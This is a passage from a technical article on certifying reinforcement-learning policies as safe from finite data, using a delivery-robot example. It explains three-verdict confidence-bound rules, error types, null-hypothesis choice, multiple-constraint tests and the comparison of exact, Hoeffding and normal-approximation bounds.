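# Certifying a learned policy as safe from finite data: false acceptance and false rejection

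## Policies, constraints and the three verdicts

Certifying a learned policy as safe from finite data means deciding, from a limited number of recorded runs, whether the policy keeps within its safety limits. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In most current work it is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, a method that awards points for good outcomes and adjusts the network to earn more points. Such a network may steer a robot or set a patient's insulin dose. Nobody can tell from its millions of internal numbers how often it will do harm, so whoever approves it has to judge it by watching it act or studying records.

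People who inspect goods or run drug trials have faced this kind of decision for far longer, and the field borrows much of its vocabulary from them. Data can reliably show that a policy breaks a limit, but showing that it keeps the limit takes more data and more assumptions.

### The constrained problem

For a robot that delivers parcels along city pavements, one run is a complete round trip from the depot. At each step, the robot's policy π receives the current situation, called the state s, and picks an action a, such as braking or turning left, with probability π(a|s). A run τ, also called a trajectory, lists the state, action, reward and safety penalty at every step. The rewards add up to the return R(τ), which measures how well the robot did its job. The penalties add up to the cost C(τ), which is never negative. The robot might earn one point per parcel, less a little for every minute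 on the road. Its cost might be 1 if it passes a pedestrian too fast and too close during the run, and 0 otherwise.

Two rounds under one policy come out differently, because the pedestrians differ. What matters is therefore the average over all the runs the policy could produce: the expected return J(π) and the expected cost J_c(π). The designer's problem is then

maximise J(π) over policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ b,

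where b is the limit. Researchers call this setting a constrained Markov decision process; "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the usual division of labour, in which the reward measures task performance and the cost measures safety. When the cost of a run is either 0 or 1, as with the robot, J_c(π) is simply the violation rate, the probability that a run breaks the rule. A limit of b = 0.02 then allows close passes in one round out of fifty on average.

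Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a limit on expected cost does not guarantee that every run stays below it. They add that the expected cost is an average over infinitely many runs, so an experimenter can only estimate it. If the robot's cost counted seconds spent too close to people, with a limit of two seconds per round on average, a policy could meet the limit by keeping its distance in 99 rounds and following somebody too closely for 200 seconds in the hundredth.

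A designer could combine the penalties and the reward into one number, but then enough parcels would offset a near miss. A high total can be misleading even when the reward seems to include the safety rule. *VESPA* (2026), a paper on adapting policies until software can prove them safe, describes a control benchmark in which the policy earned reward at every step until it reached an unsafe state. The researchers selected six policies with a return of at least 490 over 30 runs. They could not use average return to identify the safe policies or rank the policies by safety, and for two policies they found actual runs that broke the rule before step 200.

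In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017) found a similar problem in simulated treatment of type 1 diabetes. A conventional learning algorithm often proposed insulin policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised dangerously low blood sugar. Their algorithm, which treated low blood sugar as a separate constraint, never proposed such a policy in 200 simulated trials.

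Return and cost are kept separate, but certification usually requires a minimum return as well as a limit on cost. Otherwise, a robot that never leaves the depot would pass, because its cost is zero.

### Fresh runs and logged runs

Engineers can install the policy being judged, send the robot out 1,000 times and record what happens. Each fresh run is a direct sample of that policy's behaviour, but it also exposes pedestrians to a policy that nobody has yet approved.

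The company may also hold records of 40,000 rounds that the robot drove under last year's software. That software is the logging policy, the one that produced the data, and the verifier wants to use its records to judge a different policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) calls the logging policy the "behavior policy" and the policy under judgement the "evaluation policy". Logged rounds show what followed from the old policy's choices. If the new policy would send the robot through a courtyard that the old one always avoided, the records contain nothing about the courtyard, however many rounds there are.

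### From two answers to three

A verifier is the person or procedure that maps each dataset D about a policy to one verdict.

The formulation comes from batch reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed stock of recorded runs. The 2015 algorithm of Thomas and colleagues output either a policy or "No Solution Found", and it capped the probability of outputting a policy with too low an expected return at a level the user chose. Their 2017 framework put the same kind of requirement on any undesirable behaviour that the user could score. "No Solution Found" can mean either that the candidate policy was bad or that it was good but there were too few data to show it.

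A verifier with three verdicts separates these cases. From the data it computes a lower confidence bound L and an upper confidence bound U on the expected cost. Over the draw of the data, U lies at or above the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, and L lies at or below it with probability at least 1 − δ. The number δ is the error level, and the verifier fixes it before seeing any data, often at 0.05. The rule is then:

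- accept if U ≤ b
- reject if L > b
- inconclusive in every other case

The verifier compares the interval from L to U with the limit on the violation rate. If the whole interval is below the limit, the policy passes. If the whole interval is above the limit, the policy has broken it. If the interval contains the limit, the result is undecided, and more data would narrow the interval.

Suppose the robot drives 1,000 fresh rounds, the limit is 2% and δ is 0.05 for each bound. If 8 rounds include a close pass, a standard exact method for counts gives an interval of 0.4% to 1.4% for the true rate, and the verifier accepts. With 36 such rounds, the interval is 2.7% to 4.7%, and the verifier rejects. With 17, the interval is 1.1% to 2.5%, and with 23 it is 1.6% to 3.2%. Both of these results are inconclusive because the intervals contain the limit, even though the observed rate is under the limit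 in the first case (1.7%) and over it in the second (2.3%). At these settings, the verifier accepts at 12 or fewer violating rounds and rejects at 29 or more.

The robot with 17 violating rounds and the robot with 36 both failed to get a certificate. The first is only uncertified and needs more rounds, whereas the second has been shown to break its limit and needs a different policy. Many papers use the word "reject" for both. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026), which is about software agents that propose changes to their own prompts, tools or policies, uses the word in both a narrow and a broad sense. The text distinguishes accepted, rejected and inconclusive changes, and recommends that operators log rejections and inconclusive results separately because the difference matters for later development and for the cost of audits. The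 pseudocode, however, returns "Reject" whenever any required condition fails. It therefore helps to check whether a policy reported as "rejected" had a lower bound above the limit or only an upper bound above it.

A verifier that computes only an upper bound cannot make the distinction. A similar problem arises in medicine with noninferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the established one. Analysts classify the result by where a confidence interval lies relative to a margin, and one of the classes is "inconclusive". *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations for the Design and Interpretation of Noninferiority Trials* re-examines published trials with two-sided intervals. In a comparison of antibiotics with surgery for acute appendicitis, the original one-sided interval did not show a difference of 27 percentage points in favour of surgery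 (95% interval 21.3 to 32.9).

Industrial standards also include the middle verdict. BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements*, the British edition of an international standard, allows a test result to be inconclusive but explicitly gives no rules for acting on such a result.

### Two errors, and power

A verifier can make two kinds of error. False acceptance is certifying a policy that exceeds its limit, and false rejection is declaring that a policy exceeds its limit when it does not. Inspectors of measuring instruments and manufactured goods have long called a similar pair consumer's risk and producer's risk, terms used in OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the international body for legal metrology. The two errors cause different harm, and a single accuracy figure does not show how often each occurs. *No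 Free Checker* (2026), a survey of roughly 150 verifiers in robot learning, therefore recommends reporting them separately. When a verifier selects training data, for example, a false positive trains the robot on a failure, while a false negative discards usable data.

The three-verdict rule limits the probability of each error to at most δ. If a policy's true expected cost is above b, the verifier accepts it only when U ≤ b, which means the upper bound U is below the true cost. This happens with probability at most δ. The same argument with the lower bound covers false rejection. Any given policy is either within its limit or beyond it, so only one of the two errors is possible for it. Its chance of a wrong verdict is therefore at most δ, even though the verifier uses two bounds.

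An inconclusive verdict counts as neither error, so a verifier that always answered "inconclusive" would never be wrong, but it would be useless. Power is the probability that a verifier certifies a policy that is in fact safe, and it depends heavily on how safe the policy is. In the robot example, with 1,000 rounds and a limit of 2%, a policy with a true violation rate of 0.5% is certified more than 99% of the time. This falls to about 79% at a true rate of 1% and about 27% at 1.5%, so a policy at 1.5% will usually get an inconclusive verdict even though it is within the limit.

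More data increase power without increasing δ. Lonkar simulated 3,000 audit campaigns for each setting, with ten proposed changes in each. When the automatic evaluator was unbiased, the procedure accepted no harmful change at any sample size. It accepted 52.6% of the beneficial changes with 5,000 observations per test, and all of them with 20,000. Before paying for a test, a client therefore needs to know its power as well as its error level.

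### What the error level does not tell

Suppose the robot passes with δ = 0.05. This error level describes the procedure. If the verifier repeated the whole exercise on many fresh datasets from a policy that exceeds its limit, at most 5% of them would lead to acceptance, provided the assumptions behind the bounds hold. The 5% is often misread as the chance that the accepted robot is unsafe. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists the corresponding error about significance tests among 25 common misreadings. Applied to the robot, its point is that if this policy does exceed its limit and the verifier has accepted it, the chance that the verdict is wrong is 100%.

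Before the data arrive, a confidence interval has a known chance of containing the true value. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* traces the confusion to applying that chance to the particular interval computed from the data. That interval either contains the value or doesn't, so the theory gives it a probability of either 0 or 1.

The OIML guide gives the two questions separate names. Global consumer's risk is the probability that a non-conforming item will pass a future test, which is the kind of quantity δ limits. Specific consumer's risk is the probability that a particular item that has passed is non-conforming. The two can differ widely. For example, a verifier might test 200 robot policies, 180 with violation rates just over 2% and 20 with a rate of 1.5%. Under the rule above, each of the 180 has about a 3.8% chance of passing, so about seven are falsely certified.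 About five of the 20 safe policies also pass. More than half of the certified policies therefore exceed the limit, even though the verifier has kept to its error level.

If the mix is reversed, with 20 policies just over the limit and 180 well below it at 1%, the same rule with the same limit and δ passes about 142 safe policies and perhaps one unsafe one. The verifier can't say how likely it is that a certified policy is unsafe without knowing what sort of policies people submit, and 1,000 rounds with a single robot provide no information about that.

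## Stating the claim and setting the error limits

A verifier has to decide what the certificate will claim, and how often it may be wrong (the error level δ), before looking at the data. A verifier who looks at the delivery robot's records first can usually find some version of the safety limit that the robot happens to meet, and δ then no longer describes how often the procedure is wrong.

### What the limit applies to

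A limit of 25 on cost could mean a cap on the average cost over all runs, on the share of runs that cost more than 25, or on a high percentile, such as the 95th, which is the cost that 95% of runs stay at or below. Suppose that under policy A three quarters of runs cost 10 and one quarter cost 50, while under policy B 96% of runs cost 5 and 4% cost 1,000.

| | Average cost (limit 25) | Share of runs over 25 (limit 5%) | 95th percentile of cost (limit 25) |
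|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 20, passes | 25%, fails | 50, fails |
| Policy B | 44.8, fails | 4%, passes | 5, passes |

The last two columns agree because the 95th percentile is at most 25 exactly when no more than 5% of runs exceed 25. The share of runs above 25 is simpler to test, since each run counts as 0 or 1, but it doesn't measure how bad the worst runs are, so Policy B would still pass if its bad runs each reached 10,000.

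The average reflects how costly the worst runs are, but it guarantees little about how many runs are bad. Because costs are never negative, Markov's inequality applies, and an average of 20 guarantees only that at most 20/25 = 80% of runs cost 25 or more. To hold that share to 5% through the average alone, a designer would have to limit the average to 1.25.

In real tests, too, the result depends on how the limit is stated. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure for testing policies that a vendor supplies without revealing how they work. They trained one simulated robot to reach a goal under an average-cost limit of 25. In 10,000 test runs its average cost was about 29, yet only 2.1% of the runs cost more than 100. They then kept the policy fixed and changed the cost threshold at which a run counts as a violation. Under small deliberate disturbances to sensing and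 movement, the upper bound on the failure rate, averaged over nine settings, was 47.5% with the threshold at 25, 19.9% at 50 and 3.3% at 100. A client who tolerates a 5% failure rate would reject the policy at a threshold of 50 and accept it at 100.

### Which claim is the default

In a statistical test, the null hypothesis is the claim that stands unless the data are strong enough evidence against it. The test limits the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true to at most δ. A verifier can take either "this policy is unsafe" or "this policy is safe" as the null hypothesis, and the choice determines whether δ limits false acceptance or false rejection.

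If the null hypothesis is that the policy is unsafe, J_c(π) > b, the verifier certifies the policy by rejecting the null. Rejecting it wrongly is a false acceptance, so the probability of false acceptance is at most δ. If the null is that the policy is safe, J_c(π) ≤ b, δ limits false rejection instead, and nothing limits false acceptance.

The difference between the two nulls is greatest when data are scarce. Suppose the robot drives only ten rounds, with a limit of 2% and δ = 0.05. With "safe" as the null, the verifier needs at least two violating rounds to reject it, because a policy exactly at the limit has an 18% chance of at least one. A policy that violates in 10% of rounds, five times the limit, passes about 74% of the time. With no data, every policy passes. With "unsafe" as the null, ten rounds are never enough to certify a policy, since even ten rounds without a violation leave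 an upper bound of 26% on the violation rate.

The three-verdict rule uses both null hypotheses. It certifies a policy only after rejecting "unsafe" and declares a violation only after rejecting "safe".

Factory inspection traditionally starts from the opposite default, that the lot is acceptable. *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, from the NIST handbook, describes plans in which an inspector draws n items and rejects the lot if more than c are defective. The type I error, wrongly rejecting the null, is then rejecting a lot of acceptable quality, which is the producer's risk. The type II error is accepting a lot at a defect level the buyer has called unacceptable, which is the consumer's risk.

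Using "good lot" as the null is harmless in such a plan because the designer chooses n and c to keep both risks low. The robot rule, with 1,000 rounds and at most 12 violations, can be read as a plan of this kind. The same null is dangerous when someone applies it to whatever data exist without first planning the test to limit both risks.

Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, used "does not meet the standard" as the null hypothesis, which makes the type I error the consumer's risk. Under the opposite null it is the producer's risk, so a report that gives only "type I error 5%" doesn't show which risk the 5% limits.

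Drug regulators also place the burden of proof on the new drug. In a non-inferiority trial, as FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes, the null hypothesis is that the new drug is worse than the established one by at least a margin M, which the sponsor fixes in advance. The drug succeeds if the upper end of a 95% interval for the shortfall lies below M, which limits the chance of a false success to 2.5%. The possible outcomes in the guidance include a drug that fails despite an estimated shortfall of zero, because the interval is wide, and a drug that passes even though the data show it is somewhat worse, because the whole interval lies below M.

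That guidance covers effectiveness but not safety. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) includes "non-inferior safety", which means that a treatment does not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount. A robot company could similarly claim that its new software raises the rate of close passes by at most half a percentage point over last year's. Such a claim supports the new software's safety only to the extent that the old software was safe.

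Making "unsafe" the null hypothesis protects against accepting a policy because the dataset is small, but not against accepting one because the test could not have revealed the danger. On nearly empty pavements, almost any policy would record few close passes. Trial statisticians call the ability to detect a real difference assay sensitivity. The European Medicines Agency warns that treatments look more alike than they are in a trial without it, which raises the chance of falsely concluding non-inferiority. In a trial designed to show a difference, a lack of assay sensitivity does not raise the chance of falsely concluding that there is one.

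Senn (1993) described this as a paradox. A trial that finds a difference shows that it was able to detect one, but a trial that succeeds in showing equivalence does not. Including a placebo group checks this ability directly, because the established drug should beat the placebo by about as much as it did in earlier trials. A verifier could similarly run a policy known to exceed the limit around the same course and check whether the test rejects it.

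### Choosing the tolerated rate and δ

The limit b, not δ, sets how much harm an approved policy may do. Suppose the company's fleet drives 400 rounds a day, or 146,000 a year. A limit of 2% then permits 2,920 close passes a year. If one close pass in a thousand injures somebody, the limit permits about three injuries a year. Whoever signs off the limit is accepting that number, and no amount of data on the robot can show whether it is acceptable.

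In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want regulators to make this decision openly. They argue that the EU AI Act and similar frameworks require evidence of safety but give neither a tolerated failure rate nor a method for checking one. Under their proposal, a public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions in which it must hold. The developer then computes an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system is certified only if the bound does not exceed the authority's figure. They model this on aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. They write δ for the tolerated failure rate, which is b here, and 1 − α for the confidence level.

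Separating the two stages is sensible because it prevents a developer from choosing the threshold after seeing the results. The technical stage is less convincing. Levy and Perl illustrate it with an automatic braking system, dividing the permitted failures among glare, lens damage and sensor noise, but they give no test results from an actual system. They also adopt the aviation figure, which is per hour of operation, but their tools estimate the chance of an error per disturbed image, so a regulator would have to work out how the two relate. Showing with 99% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in a billion takes about 4.6 billion independent trials without a failure, unless the verifier adds assumptions. Their tools assume that certain confidence scores follow a normal distribution, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee does not hold without this assumption.

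Once the limit is fixed, the costs of the two mistakes can guide the choice of δ. Suppose that certifying an over-limit robot policy costs the company £2 million in claims and recalls, and that withholding a certificate from a safe one costs £100,000 in delay. Suppose also that one submitted policy in five has a violation rate just over 2%, and that the other four have a rate of 1%. After 1,000 rounds, the expected loss per submitted policy is

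0.2 × £2,000,000 × P(certified, if over the limit) + 0.8 × £100,000 × P(not certified, if safe).

| Certify at up to | Over-limit policy certified | Safe policy not certified | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 violations | 0.2% | 66.8% | £54,200 |
| 10 violations | 1.0% | 41.7% | £37,500 |
| 12 violations | 3.8% | 20.7% | £31,600 |
| 14 violations | 10.3% | 8.2% | £47,600 |

A cut-off of 12 violations gives the lowest loss, and at these costs δ = 0.05 happens to produce the same cut-off. If a false acceptance costs £20 million, the best cut-off falls to 8 violations, with a false-acceptance probability of 0.2% and an expected loss of about £61,200. Refusing every policy without testing would cost £80,000, so the 1,000 rounds reduce the expected loss by only about £18,800, and the company should consider driving more.

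The calculation depends on the mix of submitted policies, which the company may not know. A simpler method that doesn't require the mix is to limit the expected loss for each over-limit policy submitted. If the company will accept an expected loss of at most £50,000 per such policy, and each false acceptance costs £2 million, it should set δ = 50,000/2,000,000 = 0.025.

### Several limits and a minimum return

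Most certificates combine several requirements. The delivery robot might have separate limits on close passes, kerb strikes and blocked doorways, as well as a minimum return. Each requirement has its own test. The tests for costs use an upper bound, while the test for the return uses a lower bound and passes if that bound is at or above the minimum.

People who know that repeated testing produces false alarms often tighten every test in such a list. For acceptance this is unnecessary, provided that every test has to pass. Suppose the policy breaks requirement j. The verifier accepts only if all m tests pass, and test j is one of them, so

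P(accept) ≤ P(test j passes) ≤ δ.

The argument works whichever requirement the policy breaks, and the tests need not be independent. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Berger proposed it for goods such as upholstery fabric, which must meet nine standards for strength, colourfastness, flammability and other properties. He also showed that, under mild conditions, the bound is exact. The probability of false acceptance comes closest to δ when a product just misses one standard and meets the others easily.

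Tightening the tests anyway makes false rejection more likely. With five requirements, a verifier who divides δ = 0.05 by five certifies the robot on close passes only if it has at most 9 violations in 1,000 rounds, instead of at most 12. A policy with a true violation rate of 1% then has a 46% chance of passing that test, down from 79%.

Rejection works differently, because the verifier rejects if any one test shows a violation. Suppose the policy meets all m requirements. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

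P(reject) ≤ P(test 1 wrongly shows a violation) + … + P(test m wrongly shows a violation) ≤ mδ.

With ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the probability of false rejection is 40%. It would be 50% if the tests were dependent and no two false alarms could occur together. To keep the overall probability of false rejection at or below δ, the verifier can run each of the m rejection tests at δ/m. With four requirements and δ = 0.05, it would compute the acceptance bounds at 0.05 and the rejection bounds at 0.0125.

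Requiring every test to pass limits false acceptance but reduces power. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, analyze this problem for experiments at Spotify, where a change must not worsen any "guardrail" measure by more than a set margin. If ten independent guardrails each have 80% power, all ten pass with probability 0.8¹⁰, or less than 11%. To correct for this, they divide the permitted chance of missing a good change among the tests. With four requirements, each test needs 95% power to give 80% overall, which requires more data.

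Spotify's rule also requires an improvement in at least one success measure. A single lucky result could meet this requirement, so Schultzberg and colleagues divide the error level among the success measures but keep the guardrail tests at the full level. A verifier can check someone else's protocol the same way, by asking whether one false pass would be enough to produce a certificate.

Some procedures also divide the error level among guardrails. In *SNPL*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) choose among policies for sending text messages and require that, with probability at least 1 − α, the chosen policy breaks none of its guardrails. They divide the error level across every combination of policy and guardrail. A pass-or-fail verdict on one policy fixed in advance doesn't need the division among guardrails, but the division ensures that all the reported bounds are simultaneously correct with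 probability 1 − α, which matters if the client will use the individual figures. Choosing among many candidate policies needs its own correction.

### Counting any failure as one

Separate tests can still miss a problem when runs end early. Costs add up over the steps of a run, so a robot that falls over or stops after a few seconds has little time to accumulate them. GS and colleagues tested a simulated walking robot whose average cost was about 30 in normal conditions. When they added modest noise to its sensors, the robot failed its task in 91% of runs, yet it seemed safer because its average cost fell to 3 and none of 10,000 runs exceeded the cost threshold of 100.

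A run τ fails if it misses its goal or if its cost C(τ) exceeds the threshold. A policy passes if the upper bound on this combined failure rate is at most 5%. Of twelve policies tested without disturbances, two passed.

The merged measure is stricter than two separate tests with the same limit. One simulated car missed its goal in 1.6% of runs and exceeded the cost threshold in 3.0%. The upper bounds were 2.0% and 3.4%, so it would have passed both tests at 5%. Its combined failure rate was 4.6%, with an upper bound of 5.1%, so it failed the merged test. If a client requires that at most one run in twenty go wrong in any way, the merged measure tests that requirement directly. But it counts a late parcel the same as a collision, so a certificate should also give the separate rates, as GS and colleagues do.

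The car's verdict also depended on how they framed the claim. They tested each policy at nine levels of disturbance and reported the levels at which it passed. Each level offers another chance of a false pass, so they were right to divide their 10% error level by nine. If they had tested only the undisturbed condition, at the full 10%, the same 460 failures in 10,000 runs would have given an upper bound of about 4.9%, and the car would have passed. The data didn't show that the car broke the limit either, because the lower bound was about 4.1%, which is below the limit. The recorded "Fail" is therefore an inconclusive result under the three-verdict rule.

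## Counting violations in fresh runs

Once the claim and δ are fixed, the simplest test is to run the policy n times and count the runs that break the rule. The count k is all the verifier needs, as long as the policy stays the same throughout and no run influences another. Each run then breaks the rule with the same probability p, the violation rate, and the count follows the binomial distribution:

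P(X = k) = C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs are the violating ones.

### The exact bounds

The observed rate k/n is the natural estimate of p, but a verdict needs bounds. Clopper and Pearson published the standard method in 1934. It goes through the possible values of p and keeps those under which the observed count would not be too surprising. The upper bound U is the rate at which a count of k or fewer has probability exactly δ, and the lower bound L is the rate at which a count of k or more has probability exactly δ:

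P(X ≤ k; U) = δ and P(X ≥ k; L) = δ.

If no run violates, L is 0, and if every run does, U is 1.

The upper bound U falls below the true rate p with probability at most δ. Low counts become less likely as the rate rises, so U is below p only when the observed count k satisfies P(X ≤ k; p) < δ. Let k* be the largest such count. The bound then fails exactly when the count is k* or lower, which has probability P(X ≤ k*; p) < δ. This holds for any number of runs, and the same reasoning applies to L.

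A spreadsheet can solve these equations, because U is the 1 − δ quantile of the beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. For 4 violations in 200 runs, the formula BETA.INV(0.95, 5, 196) returns 0.045. For L, the formula is BETA.INV(0.05, k, n − k + 1).

### Two hundred runs

Suppose the delivery company tests an early version of its robot with a looser limit of 5%. The robot drives 200 rounds, and the verifier uses a one-sided 95% bound on each side. For the verdict alone, it is enough to ask how a policy exactly at the limit would behave. Such a policy averages 10 violating rounds in 200, and the binomial formula gives these probabilities:

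| Count in 200 rounds | Probability at a true rate of 5% | Bound for the count nearest 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 2.6% | U = 4.5% |
| 5 or fewer | 6.2% | U = 5.2% |
| 15 or more | 7.8% | L = 4.7% |
| 16 or more | 4.4% | L = 5.1% |

The verifier therefore accepts at 4 or fewer violations, rejects at 16 or more, and reports an inconclusive result from 5 to 15. Five violations are too many for a certificate, even though the observed rate of 2.5% is half the limit.

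The chance of each verdict depends on the true rate:

| True violation rate | Accept | Inconclusive | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 5.2% | under 0.01% |
| 2.5% | 43.8% | 56.2% | under 0.01% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 92.9% | 4.4% |
| 10% | under 0.01% | 14.3% | 85.7% |

Wrong verdicts are rare in every row, but 200 rounds are often too few to give a definite verdict. For a policy whose violation rate is half the limit, the test is more likely than not to be inconclusive.

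The chance of accepting a policy just over the limit is 2.6%, although the verifier was prepared to tolerate 5%. The cut-off must be a whole number, and raising it from 4 to 5 would increase that chance to 6.2%, so the verifier has to keep it at 4. With eight more rounds, 208 in total, the cut-off can rise to 5 while the chance of accepting a policy just over the limit is 4.9%. A policy with a 2.5% violation rate then passes 58% of the time instead of 44%. Someone planning a test should therefore choose n just large enough to raise the cut-off, and do so before the first run.

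### Clean records and the rule of three

When no run violates, the equation for U becomes (1 − U)ⁿ = δ, so

U = 1 − δ^(1/n).

After 200 rounds without a violation, the upper bound is 1.49%. For δ = 0.05, the rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n, which gives 1.5% here. This works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and it is safe because it always slightly overestimates the bound. The numerator is 2.3 for 90% confidence and 4.6 for 99%. The 99% figure gives the 4.6 billion failure-free trials for the aviation standard.

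By the same formula, certifying a limit b takes ln δ / ln(1 − b) clean runs, rounded up. At 95% confidence, a 5% limit takes 59 clean runs and a 1% limit takes 299. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gets the same 299 for tests that try to provoke harmful answers from AI models, and traces the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. AdvBench is a set of 520 such prompts. If they behave like independent trials, a model that gives no harmful answer to any of them has an upper bound of about 0.6% on its rate of harmful answers, which is within the 1% limit. Ruling out a rate of one harmful answer in 100,000 prompts takes 300,000 clean answers by the rule of three.

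A test needs at least 59 runs to certify a 5% limit at this confidence, but a test that short often rejects good policies because a single violation prevents acceptance. A policy with a true violation rate of 1% passes only 55% of the time, and one with a rate of 2.5% only 22% of the time. The same policies pass the 200-run test 95% and 44% of the time, respectively.

GS and colleagues give the number of runs needed for each count of failures when the limit is 5% and the confidence is 90%:

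| Failures | Runs needed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 132 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

They suggest using these figures adaptively, adding runs only while certification still looks feasible. That saves effort, but the 90% in each row holds only if the verifier chose that number of runs beforehand, not if they move down the table until the policy passes. Suppose a policy's failure rate is just over the 5% limit. It has a 9.9% chance of passing at 45 runs. If a verifier who sees one failure then continues to 77 runs, and accepts if there is no second failure, the total chance of false acceptance is already 14.5%.

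### How the number of runs grows near the limit

The more useful planning question is how many runs give a safe policy a good chance of passing. For large n, the acceptance cut-off lies about 1.64 standard errors below the limit b, where a standard error is the typical distance between an observed rate and the true one. For an 80% chance of acceptance, the cut-off must also lie about 0.84 standard errors above the policy's true rate p. Putting the two distances together gives

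n ≈ [1.64 √(b(1 − b)) + 0.84 √(p(1 − p))]² / (b − p)².

With a limit of 5%, the results are:

| True rate | Gap to the limit | Runs for an 80% chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 points | about 120 |
| 2.5% | 2.5 points | about 380 |
| 4% | 1 point | about 2,700 |
| 4.5% | 0.5 points | about 11,400 |
| 4.9% | 0.1 points | about 292,000 |

The numerator changes little from row to row, so the squared gap in the denominator mostly determines the number of runs. Halving the gap from 1 point to 0.5 requires about four times as many runs. The formula is approximate but accurate enough for planning. For the 1% policy, the exact calculation gives 124 runs with at most 2 violations allowed.

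A developer can therefore reduce the number of test runs needed by making the policy safer. Lowering the true violation rate from 4% to 2.5% cuts the test from 2,700 runs to 380. If each run is a real trip past pedestrians, this may help more than any improvement in the statistics.

### Hoeffding's bound and the normal approximation

Many papers use other formulas for the bounds. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of any independent quantities that stay within a fixed range, including runs scored 0 or 1. It gives

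U = k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

with a minus sign for L. The formula is valid for every n and every p, but it adds the same margin whatever the count. With 200 runs and δ = 0.05, the margin is 8.7 percentage points, so even a clean record cannot certify a 5% limit. That would take 600 clean runs instead of 59.

Hoeffding's formula sets a margin wide enough for a rate near 50%, where counts vary most from one test to the next. Counts vary much less when the rate is near zero, but the formula doesn't take this into account. The bound is even looser for quantities with a wide range. GS and colleagues applied the formula to average return, and for their goal-reaching robot they got a lower bound of −278 from an average of 21.7 over 10,000 runs. That margin of about 300 points corresponds to an assumed range of about 20,000 points.

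The textbook normal approximation, also called the Wald interval, fails in the more dangerous direction. It estimates the spread from the observed rate p̂ = k/n:

U = p̂ + 1.64 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

If no run has a violation, p̂ and the square root are both 0, so the upper bound is also 0. A single run without a violation would then be enough to certify the policy for any limit. A policy with a 10% violation rate has a 35% chance of showing no violations in ten runs, in which case its upper bound would be 0.

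The trouble persists at low counts above zero, because a lucky sample makes both the estimate and the margin too small:

| Method, 200 runs, limit 5% | Accept at | Reject at | Chance of accepting a policy just over 5% | Clean runs that certify 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 4 or fewer | 16 or more | 2.6% | 59 |
| Hoeffding | never | 28 or more | 0% | 600 |
| Normal approximation | 6 or fewer | 17 or more | 12.4% | 1 |

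A verifier who uses the normal approximation thus accepts unsafe policies more than twice as often as the stated 5%, and also demands more evidence than necessary before rejecting a policy. GS and colleagues avoid the approximation for failure rates because it is unreliable near 0 and 1. Much of the error comes from the rate at which the formula computes the spread. Computing the spread at the limit, √(b(1 − b)/n), brings the cut-offs in this example back to 4 and 16. But the exact bound takes only one line in a spreadsheet, so there is little reason to use an approximation for counts. When someone else's certificate rests on a handful of violations, the first thing to check is which formula produced the bound.

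### Accepting and rejecting policies under noise

GS and colleagues applied the exact bound to the combined failure rate of their simulated robots under many kinds of disturbance, with a cost threshold of 100 and a limit of 5%. They started every run from a fresh random state with new noise, so the runs were independent by design. Independence is much harder to achieve in tests on a real pavement.

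Adding a lower bound to their upper one, at the same error level of about 1.1%, gives three verdicts for a selection of their results:

| Policy and disturbance | Observed failures | Bounds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-reaching robot, none | 2.9% | 2.5% to 3.3% | accept |
| Goal-reaching robot, random noise of 10% in its movements | 3.0% | 2.6% to 3.4% | accept |
| Goal-reaching robot, random noise of 5% in its sensors | 38.9% | 37.8% to 40.0% | reject |
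| Walking robot, deliberate disturbance of 0.06 to movement and 0.03 to sensors | 4.6% | 4.2% to 5.1% | inconclusive |
| Walking robot, deliberate disturbance of 0.06 to both | 6.4% | 5.8% to 6.9% | reject |

The last three rows all carry the label "Fail" in the original, including the inconclusive one.

The goal-reaching robot tolerated errors in its movements well, but not small errors in what it sensed. A certificate from the first two rows would be correct but would still mislead a buyer whose sensors are noisy. The robot also passed all nine settings of the deliberate disturbance, which GS and colleagues call adversarial, with upper bounds between 3.1% and 3.5%. Random sensor noise of a similar nominal size did far more damage, so passing a test labelled adversarial gave no assurance about ordinary noise.

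The bounds also apply only to the individual networks tested. GS and colleagues trained one network for each combination of robot and training method, from a single random starting point. Ten thousand runs give a very precise estimate of a network's failure rate, but a second network trained the same way could behave differently.

### Miles without a death

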